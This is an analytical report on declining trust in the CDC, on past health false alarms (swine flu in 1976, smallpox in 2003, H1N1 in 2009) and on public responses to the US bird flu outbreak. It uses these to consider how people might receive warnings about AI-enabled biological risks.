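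People who distrust health agencies now fall into two groups that disagree about most of what the agencies do. In Harvard's 2026 poll, 65 per cent of Republicans but 18 per cent of Democrats supported reducing the childhood vaccine schedule. In KFF's January poll, 79 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children. Many Republicans who turned against the CDC in 2021 probably thought it had done too much, while many Democrats who turned against it in 2025 think it is doing too little or acting on bad advice. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of all adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal recommendations too much, and 61 per cent that the agencies had cut programmes too far.

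These two groups could react quite differently to the same warning about AI and biology. People still angry about the restrictions of 2020 may resent it, while people who think the government has stopped taking infectious disease seriously may welcome it. A message test should therefore not combine them into one "low trust" group.

The group of people who distrust the CDC could also change again. Brian Castrucci, who heads the de Beaumont Foundation, told Grabenstein it was unclear whether Republican support would drop under another Democratic president. If it does, a 2026 study of people who distrust the agency may describe a different group from the distrustful people who hear warnings in 2030.

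The two groups largely share a doubt about the agencies' independence. KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* reports that 63 per cent of adults, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, lack confidence that federal health agencies can act without interference from outside interests. KFF also warns that the agencies may lose one group's trust by acting to win back another's. Suspicion of outside interests is closer to the charge of fearmongering than any opinion about vaccines, because both concern whose purposes the speaker serves.

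### Who people still believe

Americans still trust some sources of health information. In KFF's July 2026 figures, 86 per cent trusted their own doctor for reliable information, and doctors were the only source that large majorities in every party trusted. In the Harvard poll, 66 per cent trusted state health departments and 70 per cent trusted local ones. A March 2026 Annenberg poll, which Grabenstein also reports, found that about three quarters of people were likely to trust the American Medical Association and similar professional bodies, while about six in ten found the CDC trustworthy.

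In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2026, 47 per cent of adults viewed the CDC favourably and 39 per cent unfavourably (Atske, 2026, *How Americans View Federal Agencies*). The National Weather Service was popular across the political spectrum, with 72 per cent favourable and 13 per cent unfavourable, even though most of its tornado warnings are false alarms. People seem able to tolerate a great many false alarms from a source whose motives they do not question, which is some reason to think that the number of AI-biology warnings matters less than who gives them.

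### Does distrust carry over to warnings about AI?

None of these polls asked about warnings of AI-enabled bioterrorism, so they are not direct evidence that people who distrust the CDC will also discount a warning from Anthropic or a biosecurity researcher. They can, however, show whether distrust has spread from the CDC to other sources in the past.

Distrust of the CDC seems to have spread to similar institutions. State and local health departments do not answer to Kennedy, yet in the Harvard poll trust in them fell by 14 and 12 points between 2025 and 2026, about half as much as the 27-point fall for the CDC. People's trust in their own doctors held up. The departments' decline may partly have other causes. People might have had separate complaints about their local departments, or might have answered in a more partisan mood after the political questions that Jamieson noticed. If distrust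 did spread from the CDC, it spread less to institutions less like the CDC, so it may have little effect on trust in AI companies.

Trust in scientists is a more useful measure than trust in the CDC, since many of the people warning about AI and biology are scientists outside government. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew survey from October 2025 in which 77 per cent of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, down from 87 per cent in April 2020. Among Republicans, confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, when their opinion of the CDC also fell sharply, and it has stayed near two thirds since. In the October 2025 survey it was 65 per cent among Republicans and 90 per cent among Democrats.

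In 2025, by contrast, Gallup found that the share of Democrats who rated the CDC's work as good had almost halved in a year, while the share of Republicans who did so had risen by ten points. Confidence in scientists hardly changed in either party over the same year. Opinion of the agency can therefore change a lot in both parties without a similar change in opinion of scientists.

Whether distrust of the CDC spreads to scientists probably depends on whom people blame. Democrats in 2025 blamed the people running the CDC, so they had no reason to think less of scientists, many of whom were criticising the same people. Republicans in 2020 and 2021 may have blamed the experts themselves, or something else, such as anger at school closures, may have lowered their trust in both the CDC and scientists. *The surprising truth about trust in science* treats the fall in strong confidence in science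 as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. That wider loss has continued. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows in Gallup's measures of trust in all three branches of government, and AP's *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (2026) describes majorities with little or no trust in what the federal government tells them about elections, foreign affairs or the environment. A federal warning about AI would probably meet some of that distrust even among people with no opinion of the CDC.

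Researchers could test directly whether distrust of the CDC carries over to warnings about AI and biology by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the speaker. If people who distrust the CDC rejected the warning from a CDC official but accepted it from a university biologist, their distrust would be specific to the agency. If they rejected it from both, the cause might be the subject or a general distrust of experts. The researchers would also need to record each person's political party, for the reasons above.

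Whatever people think of the CDC, they may doubt a chief executive who says that his own product could help start a pandemic. Business leaders and elected officials rank at the bottom of Pew's list of groups that Americans trust to act in the public interest, while scientists and the military rank near the top. KFF found in April 2026 that trust in the food, agriculture and drug industries to act in the public's interest was also low. Based on these figures, a warning about engineered viruses should be more credible from a university biologist or a retired general than from the head of an AI company, though people who trust scientists as a group may not believe one scientist making a disputed claim. The biologist's advantage would be smaller among Republicans, about a third of whom lack confidence in scientists. Partisan views of AI may also affect how people respond to these warnings.

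Distrust of the CDC could also change how people respond to a warning they believe. Someone may accept that an AI-designed virus is possible but doubt that the CDC could handle the outbreak. Frightening messages work better on people who think something can be done, so that person might worry and do nothing. Or they might decide that the country has to prevent anyone from making the virus because it can't rely on its response to an outbreak, and so support safety rules for AI models more strongly. Democrats who think the government has cut its health programmes too far seem more likely to have this second reaction.

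## Three alarms before COVID-19: swine flu in 1976, smallpox in 2003, H1N1 in 2009

Critics accused health officials of raising false alarms long before COVID-19. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a flu pandemic that never arrived. In 2003 it asked health workers to accept a risky vaccine in case terrorists released smallpox, and most of them declined. In 2009 WHO declared a flu pandemic that killed far fewer people than many experts had feared. The smallpox campaign is the closest precedent for an AI-biology warning, because it also concerned an attack that nobody had yet carried out, but all three give some idea of the harm an alarm does when the disaster does not follow.

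### Swine flu, 1976

In January and February 1976, soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One of them left his sick bed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, a physician who later studied the episode, told WNYC Studios that the cause was swine flu, the same type of virus that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic.

David Sencer, the CDC's director, urged his superiors to vaccinate everybody. In March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to do so before December, and Congress provided $135 million. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next administration's health secretary, reconstructs what followed. Vaccination began late, on 1 October, because officials had trouble settling the dose for children and nobody had agreed who would be liable for injuries. On 16 December the government suspended the campaign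 to investigate a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition that often paralyses and sometimes kills, and mass vaccination never resumed. By then more than 40 million civilians had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, and the pandemic had not come.

The same study's last chapter, *Reflections*, puts the risk of death from the side effect at about one in two million, which implies roughly 20 deaths among the people vaccinated. An ordinary flu season kills far more people, but without a pandemic, officials could not point to any lives the vaccine had saved.

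Sencer's memorandum to his superiors described a pandemic as a strong possibility but gave no probability. He and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give one, even to the president. Some of the scientists estimated the odds as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper, and resented having to do it. Almost every expert who advised Sencer thought a pandemic probably would not happen.

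One of Neustadt and Fineberg's interviewees laid out the advisers' reason for going ahead anyway as a grid of four boxes. If officials vaccinated and the pandemic came, they had protected the public. If it didn't come, public health was fine whether they had vaccinated or not. Only doing nothing before a real pandemic led to avoidable deaths, so they had to vaccinate. This grid treats an unnecessary campaign as harmless, ignoring side-effects and how the campaign will affect what people think of the next warning.

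Neustadt and Fineberg thought the campaign had damaged the CDC's reputation, mainly among people who followed public health closely. Doctors, journalists and members of Congress remembered it as a "fiasco" or a "disaster". A television network's science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that critics would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. They thought the effect on the general public was small and possibly positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time. They admitted, though, that nobody had good information.

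### Smallpox, 2003

On 13 December 2002, fifteen months after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would vaccinate selected soldiers and civilians against smallpox. He said the government had no information that an attack was imminent, but that "it is prudent to prepare for the possibility that terrorists would kill indiscriminately". The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), an independent review that the CDC requested, describes a three-stage plan. About 500,000 health workers on emergency response teams would volunteer for vaccination within 30 days. Up to 10 million other health workers, police officers and firefighters would be next, followed by any members of the public who insisted.

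The government was asking volunteers to take a vaccine with known and occasionally serious side-effects against a disease that no longer existed in nature. In one survey before the campaign, 61 per cent of 1,165 doctors, nurses and other hospital staff said they would accept the vaccine, and in another, 73 per cent of 1,701 did.

According to the Institute of Medicine, 38,004 civilians had accepted the smallpox vaccine by 25 July 2003, less than 8 per cent of the target for the first stage alone. The total was still below 40,000 at the end of 2004.

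Worries about heart problems explain part of this. In late March 2003 three people died of heart attacks within weeks of vaccination. Researchers later concluded that the vaccinated group would have had about as many heart attacks without the vaccine, but doctors were also finding cases of heart inflammation, which the vaccine probably did cause. The number of volunteers fell from 3,000 to 5,000 a week to a few hundred a week by the end of April, and to five in all of August 2004.

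The campaign was already failing before the heart cases. Even at 5,000 volunteers a week, the first stage would have taken almost two years instead of 30 days. *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), an audit that April by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the programme was behind the CDC's schedule.

Julie Gerberding, then the CDC's director, said that people generally attributed the low turnout to volunteers' belief that an attack was unlikely and their fear of side effects. The trade report that quotes her, *Smallpox* (2003), carried the headline "More fear of vaccine than of attack". A letter published by the National Academies compared the benefit and risk for an individual nurse. Officials described the chance of an attack as above zero but very low, so the vaccine might bring the nurse no benefit, while its risk was real.

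Practical obstacles also limited smallpox vaccination. Until 30 April 2003, no federal scheme compensated people injured by the vaccine, and some states waited for one before they began vaccinating. A nurse who could not afford to fall ill may have believed the warning and still refused the vaccine.

The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, a chapter of the same review, mainly blames the government's failure to explain itself. Officials never made clear why they had picked smallpox, why the program was urgent when no attack was imminent, or why they needed to vaccinate 500,000 people. The CDC's vaccine advisers first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. They later reached half a million by multiplying the country's roughly 5,100 hospitals by about 100 staff each, a calculation their chairman called "back-of-the-envelope."

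Many health workers thought the real reason for the smallpox vaccination campaign was Iraq. The government did not formally connect the campaign to the war, which began on 19 March 2003, but remarks by several officials and senators suggested a link. In September 2003 the American-led team searching Iraq reported that it had found no sign of smallpox, and in 2004 a Senate committee judged the earlier evidence weak. The government neither repeated nor revised its assessment of the threat, so potential volunteers drew their own conclusions.

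Secrecy made some people doubt the threat and others suspect it was worse than officials admitted. One clinician objected that it was no longer enough for a president to say "I'm worried about this; trust me". The head of a large hospital system wondered whether officials were hiding something worse, such as a weaponised form of the virus. Neither could check. People who warn about AI and biological weapons have a similar problem, because the details that would make a warning convincing could also help an attacker.

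The Institute of Medicine concluded that the campaign had compromised trust in the CDC among the state agencies and health workers it depended on. The conclusion was based on testimony, press reports, surveys and the low turnout, with no before-and-after measure of trust, so the size of the loss is unknown. The sceptics were doctors, nurses and health officials, who knew more than most people about infectious disease and were not generally hostile to vaccines. Most had supported a limited campaign in principle, but they wanted evidence of a threat before they accepted a personal risk, and they did not get it.

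The gap between what people said in the surveys and what they did is also a reason to be cautious about message tests, which usually record only what people say.

### H1N1, 2009

WHO declared an international emergency over a new strain of H1N1 flu on 25 April 2009 and a pandemic on 11 June. Governments ordered vaccine. In August, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of deaths.

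The 2009 H1N1 virus spread around the world, unlike the swine flu of 1976, so the argument was about how dangerous it was. Most people who caught it did not need hospital treatment. But the risk of death in the United States was about seven times higher for children and 12 times higher for working-age adults than in a typical flu season.

The harshest official criticism came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. In a June 2010 resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), its parliamentary assembly said that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger and caused wasted public money and "unjustified fears". The assembly also raised the possibility that drug companies had influenced WHO's decisions. It feared that people would lose confidence in health advice, which "may prove disastrous" if the next pandemic was worse. The assembly endorsed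 a report by Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, according to AFP's *Council of Europe calls for WHO flu handling probe* (2010).

WHO's reply came from a review committee convened by its director-general and chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 campaign. Flynn was among the witnesses. The committee's report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence of malfeasance and argued that critics should judge WHO by what officials knew at the time. Early figures from Mexico were frightening. Of 899 patients in hospital with the virus, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. Some critics alleged that WHO had rushed to declare a pandemic in order to trigger vaccine contracts. The committee found that WHO had waited until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, and that no critic had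 produced direct evidence of commercial influence.

A committee that WHO set up to examine WHO is not the most disinterested judge. But it had access to internal documents, and it was blunt about how the organisation had made itself look guilty:

- In May 2009 WHO edited a web page that had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Its formal definition depended only on how far a virus had spread, so the edit made the page more accurate, but WHO did not announce it, and critics concluded that it had quietly changed the definition to fit a mild virus.
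- WHO kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010. Five of them, and one further adviser, had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, but outsiders could not check.
- Critics began to allege commercial influence in July 2009. WHO first answered in December.

The evidence supports the committee's view that the charge of corruption was unproven, and the assembly's view that WHO had been secretive and slow to revise its account of the danger. Inflexible planning fits the facts better than conspiracy or simple error. In a newspaper article quoted by Inside Story, two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". The committee's account partly supports them. Governments had spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 per cent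 of the people known to have caught it, and WHO's public language still reflected the expectation of a severe virus when a much milder one appeared.

Neither the assembly nor the committee measured how the episode affected public trust. The assembly feared a loss of confidence. The committee believed that WHO had earned trust by being open in the first weeks and then lost some of it through secrecy. Both explanations concern WHO's conduct as much as its forecast. Even though it overestimated the virus, WHO could have lost less trust if it had named its advisers and announced the change to its web page.

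### Whether false alarms wear out belief

Americans' trust in the CDC was high at the start of COVID-19, so any lasting damage from these alarms was mostly gone by then. Neustadt and Fineberg had expected memories of 1976 to fade. But high trust in 2020 doesn't show how much damage the alarms did in the years between, or whether trust would have been even higher without the false alarms. Researchers can test the effect of false alarms more directly with tornado warnings, because there are many of them, with clear records of which were false and some measure of what people did next.

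The best evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the difference between an average area and one with a notably bad record, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. The result held when they measured false alarms over different areas and periods.

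Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a survey of residents of the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took shelter. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Oddly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Lim and colleagues concluded that worries about complacency "may be overblown". The survey by Trainor and colleagues falls between the two, since it found that actual false alarms reduced people's response.

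People may misremember or flatter themselves when they tell a researcher how they responded to a warning. Death counts avoid this problem, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as the kind of tornado they get or how hard it is to forecast, and a statistical adjustment may not capture all of those differences. Together, the studies make a moderate cry-wolf effect plausible and a collapse of belief unlikely. The National Weather Service's continuing popularity also supports this conclusion.

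People may react more strongly when they know that an alarm was false. In Carnation, Washington, a warning siren has gone off by mistake so often that one resident told Nautilus, for its article *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, that she would now wait to find out whether it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. She still believed in the danger and expected to feel a rush of panic, but she would lose time by waiting. In the same article, the researcher Katharina Hembach-Stunden says that much research hints that too many false alarms make people reluctant to respond.

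People in Carnation can tell whether the siren was wrong, but a warning about AI-enabled bioterrorism has no such clear test. How much a year without an attack should count against the person who gave the warning depends on what they said.

### What a quiet year costs

Suppose a listener hears a source warn that a biological attack this year is 50 per cent likely. She thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable, meaning that its probabilities are correct, or alarmist, meaning that its warnings come true only 1 per cent of the time. The year passes without an attack.

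If the source is reliable, a quiet year had a 50 per cent chance of happening. If it is alarmist, the chance was 99 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, tells her to weigh the two against each other. Because she started at even odds, the starting probabilities cancel out:

Belief that the source is reliable = 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.99) = 0.34

One quiet year has cut her belief that the source is reliable from 50 to about 34 per cent. The chance of three quiet years in a row is 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.125 if the source is reliable and 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.970 if it is alarmist. After three such years, her belief falls to 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.970), or about 11 per cent.

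Suppose the source had said 1 per cent a year, and an alarmist's warnings of this kind come true in 0.1 per cent of years. Three quiet years have a probability of 0.970 if the source is reliable and 0.997 if it is alarmist. Her belief that the source is reliable is then 0.970 ÷ (0.970 + 0.997), or about 49 per cent. She has learned almost nothing, because three quiet years were likely with either kind of source.

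The table adds a warning of 10 per cent, with the alarmist's rate at 1 per cent again.

| Warning for each year | Belief after one quiet year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of an attack | 34% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% chance of an attack | 48% | 45% | 43% |
| 1% chance of an attack | 50% | 50% | 49% |

After a 1 per cent warning, it would take about 75 years without an attack for her belief in the source to fall as much as it would in one year after a 50 per cent warning. If the attack did happen, her belief in the source of the 1 per cent warning would rise from 50 to 91 per cent.

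A warning without a number leaves listeners to supply their own. Sencer wrote "strong possibility" and gave no figure. If an official uses that phrase for a risk he privately puts at 10 per cent, some listeners will take it to mean 50 per cent. After one quiet winter, their belief in the official will have fallen to 34 per cent instead of 48, and he will feel, with some justice, that he never claimed a 50 per cent risk.

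The loss of trust also depends on how much the listener trusted the source beforehand. After one quiet year under the 50 per cent warning, someone who was 90 per cent sure that the source was reliable drops to 82 per cent, and someone who was 10 per cent sure drops to about 5. An undecided listener loses 16 points, more than either. On this arithmetic, overstated warnings do the most harm among undecided people, whom campaigners most need to persuade.

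Real listeners do not calculate like this. They forget warnings, remember dramatic ones better than careful ones, and judge a speaker's motives as well as the record. The example also assumes that each year is independent and that the source does not change its estimate as it learns more. It leaves out secrecy, which caused part of WHO's trouble in 2009. Still, the example shows that the phrase "false alarm" covers very different cases. How much credibility a source should lose after a quiet year depends on how it worded its warning, and some AI-biology warnings have given dates.

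People might reasonably back safety tests for AI models to avert a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, even if they wouldn't take a dangerous vaccine for the same reason. In the smallpox campaign, volunteers who heard that the threat was very low mostly stayed away. This is some evidence that a 1 per cent warning would not persuade people to act, but those volunteers had to accept a risk to their own health. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, in which adding a probability to a forecast improved compliance, also suggests that giving a number need not put people off.

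### Prevented, or never coming

The calculation changes if the warning led someone to act. Suppose the source says that an attack this year is 50 per cent likely if the government does nothing and 5 per cent likely if it tightens security. The government tightens security, and no attack happens. A listener who knows all this should compare a 0.95 probability of no attack with 0.99, so her belief in the source falls only from 50 to 49 per cent. A listener who remembers only "50 per cent" will cut her belief to 34 per cent. This is an example of the prevention paradox, because the second listener loses trust in the source after a warning that helped reduce the risk.

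The Institute of Medicine observed of the smallpox campaign that people will criticise officials for a costly precaution if the threat never appears, and will certainly criticise them for inaction if it does.

The paradox is a poor defence of these three alarms, however. In 1976 the vaccine can't have stopped a pandemic, because swine flu had shown no sign of returning by the time vaccination began. In 2003 the government vaccinated fewer than 40,000 civilians against a virus that nobody found in terrorists' hands. The preparations may conceivably have deterred someone, but no evidence suggests it. In 2009 the first vaccines were ready only in late September, months after the virus had spread around the world. Fineberg wrote that "we were lucky this time" and did not claim that WHO's response explained the low death toll.

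An alarmist could claim credit for every quiet year, so listeners need a way to tell prevention from exaggeration. The most convincing evidence of prevention is a trace of the threat, such as a contained outbreak or an arrested plotter. Without such evidence, the speaker can say in advance what would change the warning. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have made the swine flu vaccine at once and given it to people only after a second outbreak of a stated size. A quiet winter would then have been an outcome officials had planned for, leaving them little to explain.

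In 2003, at least one university hospital system planned how it would vaccinate its staff against smallpox, but decided to begin only if a case appeared anywhere in the world, the government shared information about a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two approved laboratories. It could take the threat seriously without asking staff to accept the risks of vaccination on trust. People warning about AI and biological weapons could likewise name the test results or incidents that would make them more or less worried.

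## Bird flu warnings to the public after COVID-19

On 25 March 2024 federal officials confirmed H5N1, the bird flu that governments had been preparing for before 2009, in American dairy cattle for the first time. The outbreak is the most direct test so far of how the public responds to a new pandemic warning after COVID-19. The warning was mild, however, because officials repeatedly told most people that they were in little danger.

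### The outbreak and the official advice

By September 2025, bird flu had infected 70 people, mostly farm workers, and nearly 1,100 dairy herds in 17 states, according to *Building trust before the next crisis*. More than 175 million poultry and other domestic birds had died or been culled since 2022. The CDC ended its emergency response in July 2025 because new cases had fallen, but the virus kept spreading.

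Bird flu returned to the news in autumn 2026. OPB's *Bird flu spreads to Washington dairy farms* (2026) reports that 27 dairy farms in Washington tested positive in three weeks, making it the 20th state with infected cattle. Three dairy workers in one Washington county caught the virus, and one, who had other health problems, died on 1 November. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes this as the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. On 23 November the CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) put the American total since 2024 at 75 human infections and three deaths, with no known spread from person to person. Oregon reported another case two days later.

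Officials advised people to avoid sick animals and raw (unpasteurised) milk. They considered pasteurised milk and shop eggs safe, and did not ask the general public to wear masks. The CDC rated the risk to the public as low and kept that rating after the death in Washington.

Some health experts sounded more alarmed, warning that bird flu and seasonal flu, circulating together, could produce a virus that spreads between humans (Gray, 2026, *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms*). Their concern rests partly on the virus's record abroad. According to WHO figures cited in *A Bipartisan Majority of Voters Support a Federal Ban on Raw Milk* (Cortland and Adcox), 463 of the 889 people worldwide known to have caught H5N1 between 2003 and April 2024 died. An American who hears that the virus kills half its victims, and then reads about farm workers with sore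 eyes, could reasonably wonder which description to believe.

The CDC has lately released little useful information about bird flu. Its November update was its first major one since June, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), and the European Union's disease agency twice noted that the United States had released few details about the latest case.

### What people knew and how much they worried

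Most Americans had heard of the outbreak but knew little about it. In August 2024, researchers led by the City University of New York's school of public health surveyed 10,000 people, half of them in rural areas. CIDRAP's *Public ignorance, apathy toward avian flu could threaten containment, researchers say* reports that only 26 per cent knew that people could catch the virus, and fewer than a fifth knew that it had spread to cattle. Ipsos (2025) polled 1,034 adults in January 2025 and found that 90 per cent had at least heard of the outbreak, but only 11 per cent said they knew a lot about it.

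The table compares the New York researchers' results with those of Ipsos and of a KFF poll of 1,322 adults in February 2025.

| Survey | Worry about themselves | Worry about everyone |
|---|---|---|
| CUNY SPH, August 2024 | 27% thought they were at risk of infection | 62% agreed that the virus threatens human health |
| Ipsos, January 2025 | 19% very or moderately concerned about catching it | 28% very or moderately concerned about a widespread human outbreak |
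| KFF, February 2025 | 50% very or somewhat concerned about their own or their family's health | 51% very or somewhat concerned that it would be the next pandemic |

KFF's figures are probably higher than those of Ipsos because the two polls offered different answer choices. Another 34 per cent told Ipsos that they were "a little" concerned about catching the virus, and some of them might have told KFF "somewhat". The 62 per cent in the first survey is also less reliable than it looks, because more than twice as many people agreed that the virus threatened human health as knew that humans could catch it. Some presumably agreed because the statement sounded right.

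In KFF's poll, 68 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans were concerned that bird flu would be the next pandemic, but concern about food prices, at 86 per cent, was high in both parties. People evidently could pay attention to bird flu when it affected egg prices.

Few people seem to have thought the warnings were exaggerated. CIDRAP's *Many US parents feel uninformed about avian flu risks, survey finds* describes a national poll of 2,021 parents in which about one in five called media reports overblown, while two in five wanted the government to do more to prevent outbreaks. Of the bird flu polls here, this one comes closest to measuring how many people saw the warnings as fearmongering, though the question was about the media rather than health officials.

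### Vaccines and the politics of COVID-19

Republicans and Democrats differed most over vaccination. In the August 2024 survey, 29 per cent of people were reluctant to take a bird flu vaccine even if the CDC recommended it, and 33 per cent were unsure. Republicans' odds of not supporting vaccination were 3.5 times those of Democrats, after adjustment for other differences. If half of Democrats supported it, only about 22 per cent of Republicans would at those odds.

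The same ratio was only about 1.6 for changes in diet, such as giving up risky foods. If Republicans had just thought bird flu unimportant, the two gaps should have been similar. The much larger gap for vaccines suggests that opinions formed during COVID-19 carried over to a new disease, most strongly for the measure people had already fought over.

Trust in the CDC also split by party. In February 2025, KFF found that 72 per cent of Democrats, 61 per cent of independents and 42 per cent of Republicans trusted it for reliable information about bird flu. KFF ran the poll a week after Kennedy took office, before most of the fall in Democrats' trust, so the results could be quite different today.

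In May 2025 Kennedy's department cancelled its funding for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine using mRNA, the technology behind the company's COVID-19 vaccine. The funding included about $590 million that the Biden administration had awarded that January. A spokesman called the technology under-tested and accused the previous administration of hiding safety concerns, so the argument over COVID-19 vaccines directly shaped preparations for a different virus. The partisan gap over a bird flu vaccine already existed nine months earlier, so the decision is evidence about the administration rather than the public.

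By summer 2026 Democrats and Republicans disagreed about whether the country was ready for any pandemic. KFF (2026) surveyed 1,321 adults in late June, during a large Ebola outbreak in central Africa. It found that 67 per cent of Democrats thought the government was less prepared than in 2020, up from 27 per cent in January 2025, while 56 per cent of Republicans thought it was more prepared, up from 44 per cent. Many Democrats now distrust the CDC, but this distrust seems to go with more concern about pandemics.

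### Did the warnings sell raw milk?

The most widely reported sign of backfire is that Americans bought more raw milk after officials told them not to. In May 2024, *'Absolutely stunning'* (Aleccia, 2024) reported figures from the market research firm NielsenIQ showing that weekly sales of raw cow's milk had been 21 to 65 per cent higher than a year earlier since the virus was discovered in cattle. Mark McAfee, who owns a raw-milk company in California, said of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), "Anything that the FDA tells our customers to do, they do the opposite." A 75-year-old customer said the reports were "accelerating my thoughts about raw milk", partly because she did not trust government officials.

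*Deliberating the scientific evidence base for influenza transmission to raw milk consumers* treats the surge as a response to the warnings and argues that alarm about a "theoretical" risk may be further eroding trust in the officials. Its evidence for the surge comes from news reports, including Aleccia's, so it does not independently confirm the figures.

Shops sold only about 4,100 units of raw cow's milk in the week of 5 May, against 66.5 million units of pasteurised milk. Even if sales had risen by the full 65 per cent, that would be about 1,600 extra units a week nationwide. Yet in a 2022 FDA study, about 1 per cent of adults, or some 2.5 million people, said they drank raw milk every week. The shop figures must therefore miss nearly all of the raw milk people drink, presumably because they buy it at farms or own a share in a cow, and cannot show what most raw-milk drinkers did after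 the warnings.

The comparison with the year before causes another difficulty. If sales had already been growing by 30 per cent a year, the spring of 2024 would have looked much the same without any warning. There were several reasons for them to grow:

- Iowa, North Dakota and Georgia legalised sales of raw milk in 2023, according to IPM Newsroom's *Demand for raw milk is strong*. The number of states allowing some form of sale had already risen from 30 in 2011 to 38 in 2019, as Feng (2026), in *Raw milk and the rejection of food safety*, notes.
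- Americans were returning to full-fat milk. Figures from the USDA Economic Research Service show whole milk's share of the market rising from 26 per cent in 2012 to 39 per cent in 2024.
- Testimonials for raw milk were popular on social media, and news reports about the surge gave it more publicity.

Another research firm, Circana, found that raw-milk sales rose 17.6 per cent in 2024, while whole-milk sales rose 3.2 per cent (The New York Times' *Got Weird?* reports both). The wider taste for full-fat milk therefore cannot explain all of the growth in raw milk. But the share of people drinking raw milk hardly changed. In the FDA's 2022 study, 4.4 per cent of adults drank it at least once a year. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Despite Risk, Many Unsure of Temperature to Heat Food to Prevent Illness* found 3 per cent in July 2024, and Food Safety News' *More than half of U.S. adults know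 drinking unpasteurized, raw milk can* (2025) reports 4 per cent in Annenberg's survey early the next year. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The warnings may not have reached enough people to cause a large reaction of any kind. In February 2025 only 39 per cent of adults told KFF that officials advised against raw milk, and half were unsure. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *With bird flu in raw milk* found that 56 per cent knew raw milk was less safe than pasteurised milk, statistically unchanged since the previous July despite half a year of news about the virus in milk.

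Some committed customers probably bought more because officials told them not to, as McAfee says, though he also had a commercial reason to say so. To show that the warnings raised sales, researchers would need weekly sales data starting before March 2024, from states that had not changed their laws, and would have to find a jump when the warnings began. The available figures support a small backfire among people who already distrusted the government and show no sign of one in the wider public.

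### Farms that did not want tests

Health officials also had trouble persuading farms and farm workers to accept testing, probably partly because of distrust. *Building trust before the next crisis* notes concerns that people affected by the outbreak would take fewer precautions if they did not trust the government's information and policies.

But even people who believe the warning may have reason to avoid a test. A farmer whose herd tests positive may lose income, and a sick worker may lose wages. Kenneth Rabin, a co-author of the August 2024 survey, pointed out that many of the workers most exposed to the virus may be undocumented, and that this could seriously hamper efforts to track infections. A worker who fears deportation has good reason to avoid a government health team. The nurses who declined the smallpox vaccine in 2003 and the British people who could not afford to self-isolate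 faced similar obstacles, which a better message would not have removed.

### Fatigue, distrust or a low risk

Most Americans who were not worried about catching bird flu had judged their own risk correctly. The country had 75 known infections among about 340 million people, or roughly one per 4.5 million, and nearly all of those infected worked with animals. Even if testing missed many cases, an office worker who drank pasteurised milk was at almost no risk. Rihn, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic characteristics that impact southeastern US consumers' awareness and concern*, found that knowing about the virus in dairy products barely changed what shoppers bought, which was consistent with the official advice. But only 15 per cent of those shoppers knew about it, so many people were probably calm because they had not been paying attention. The CUNY SPH's *Americans don’t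 think bird flu is a threat, study suggests* (2025) calls this ignorance and apathy, and warns that it could make a larger outbreak harder to contain.

Distrust explains the vaccine results better than low risk does. The New York researchers asked about a vaccine that the CDC had recommended, and the agency would be unlikely to recommend one to everybody unless the danger had grown. Many people were still reluctant, and reluctance differed greatly by political party.

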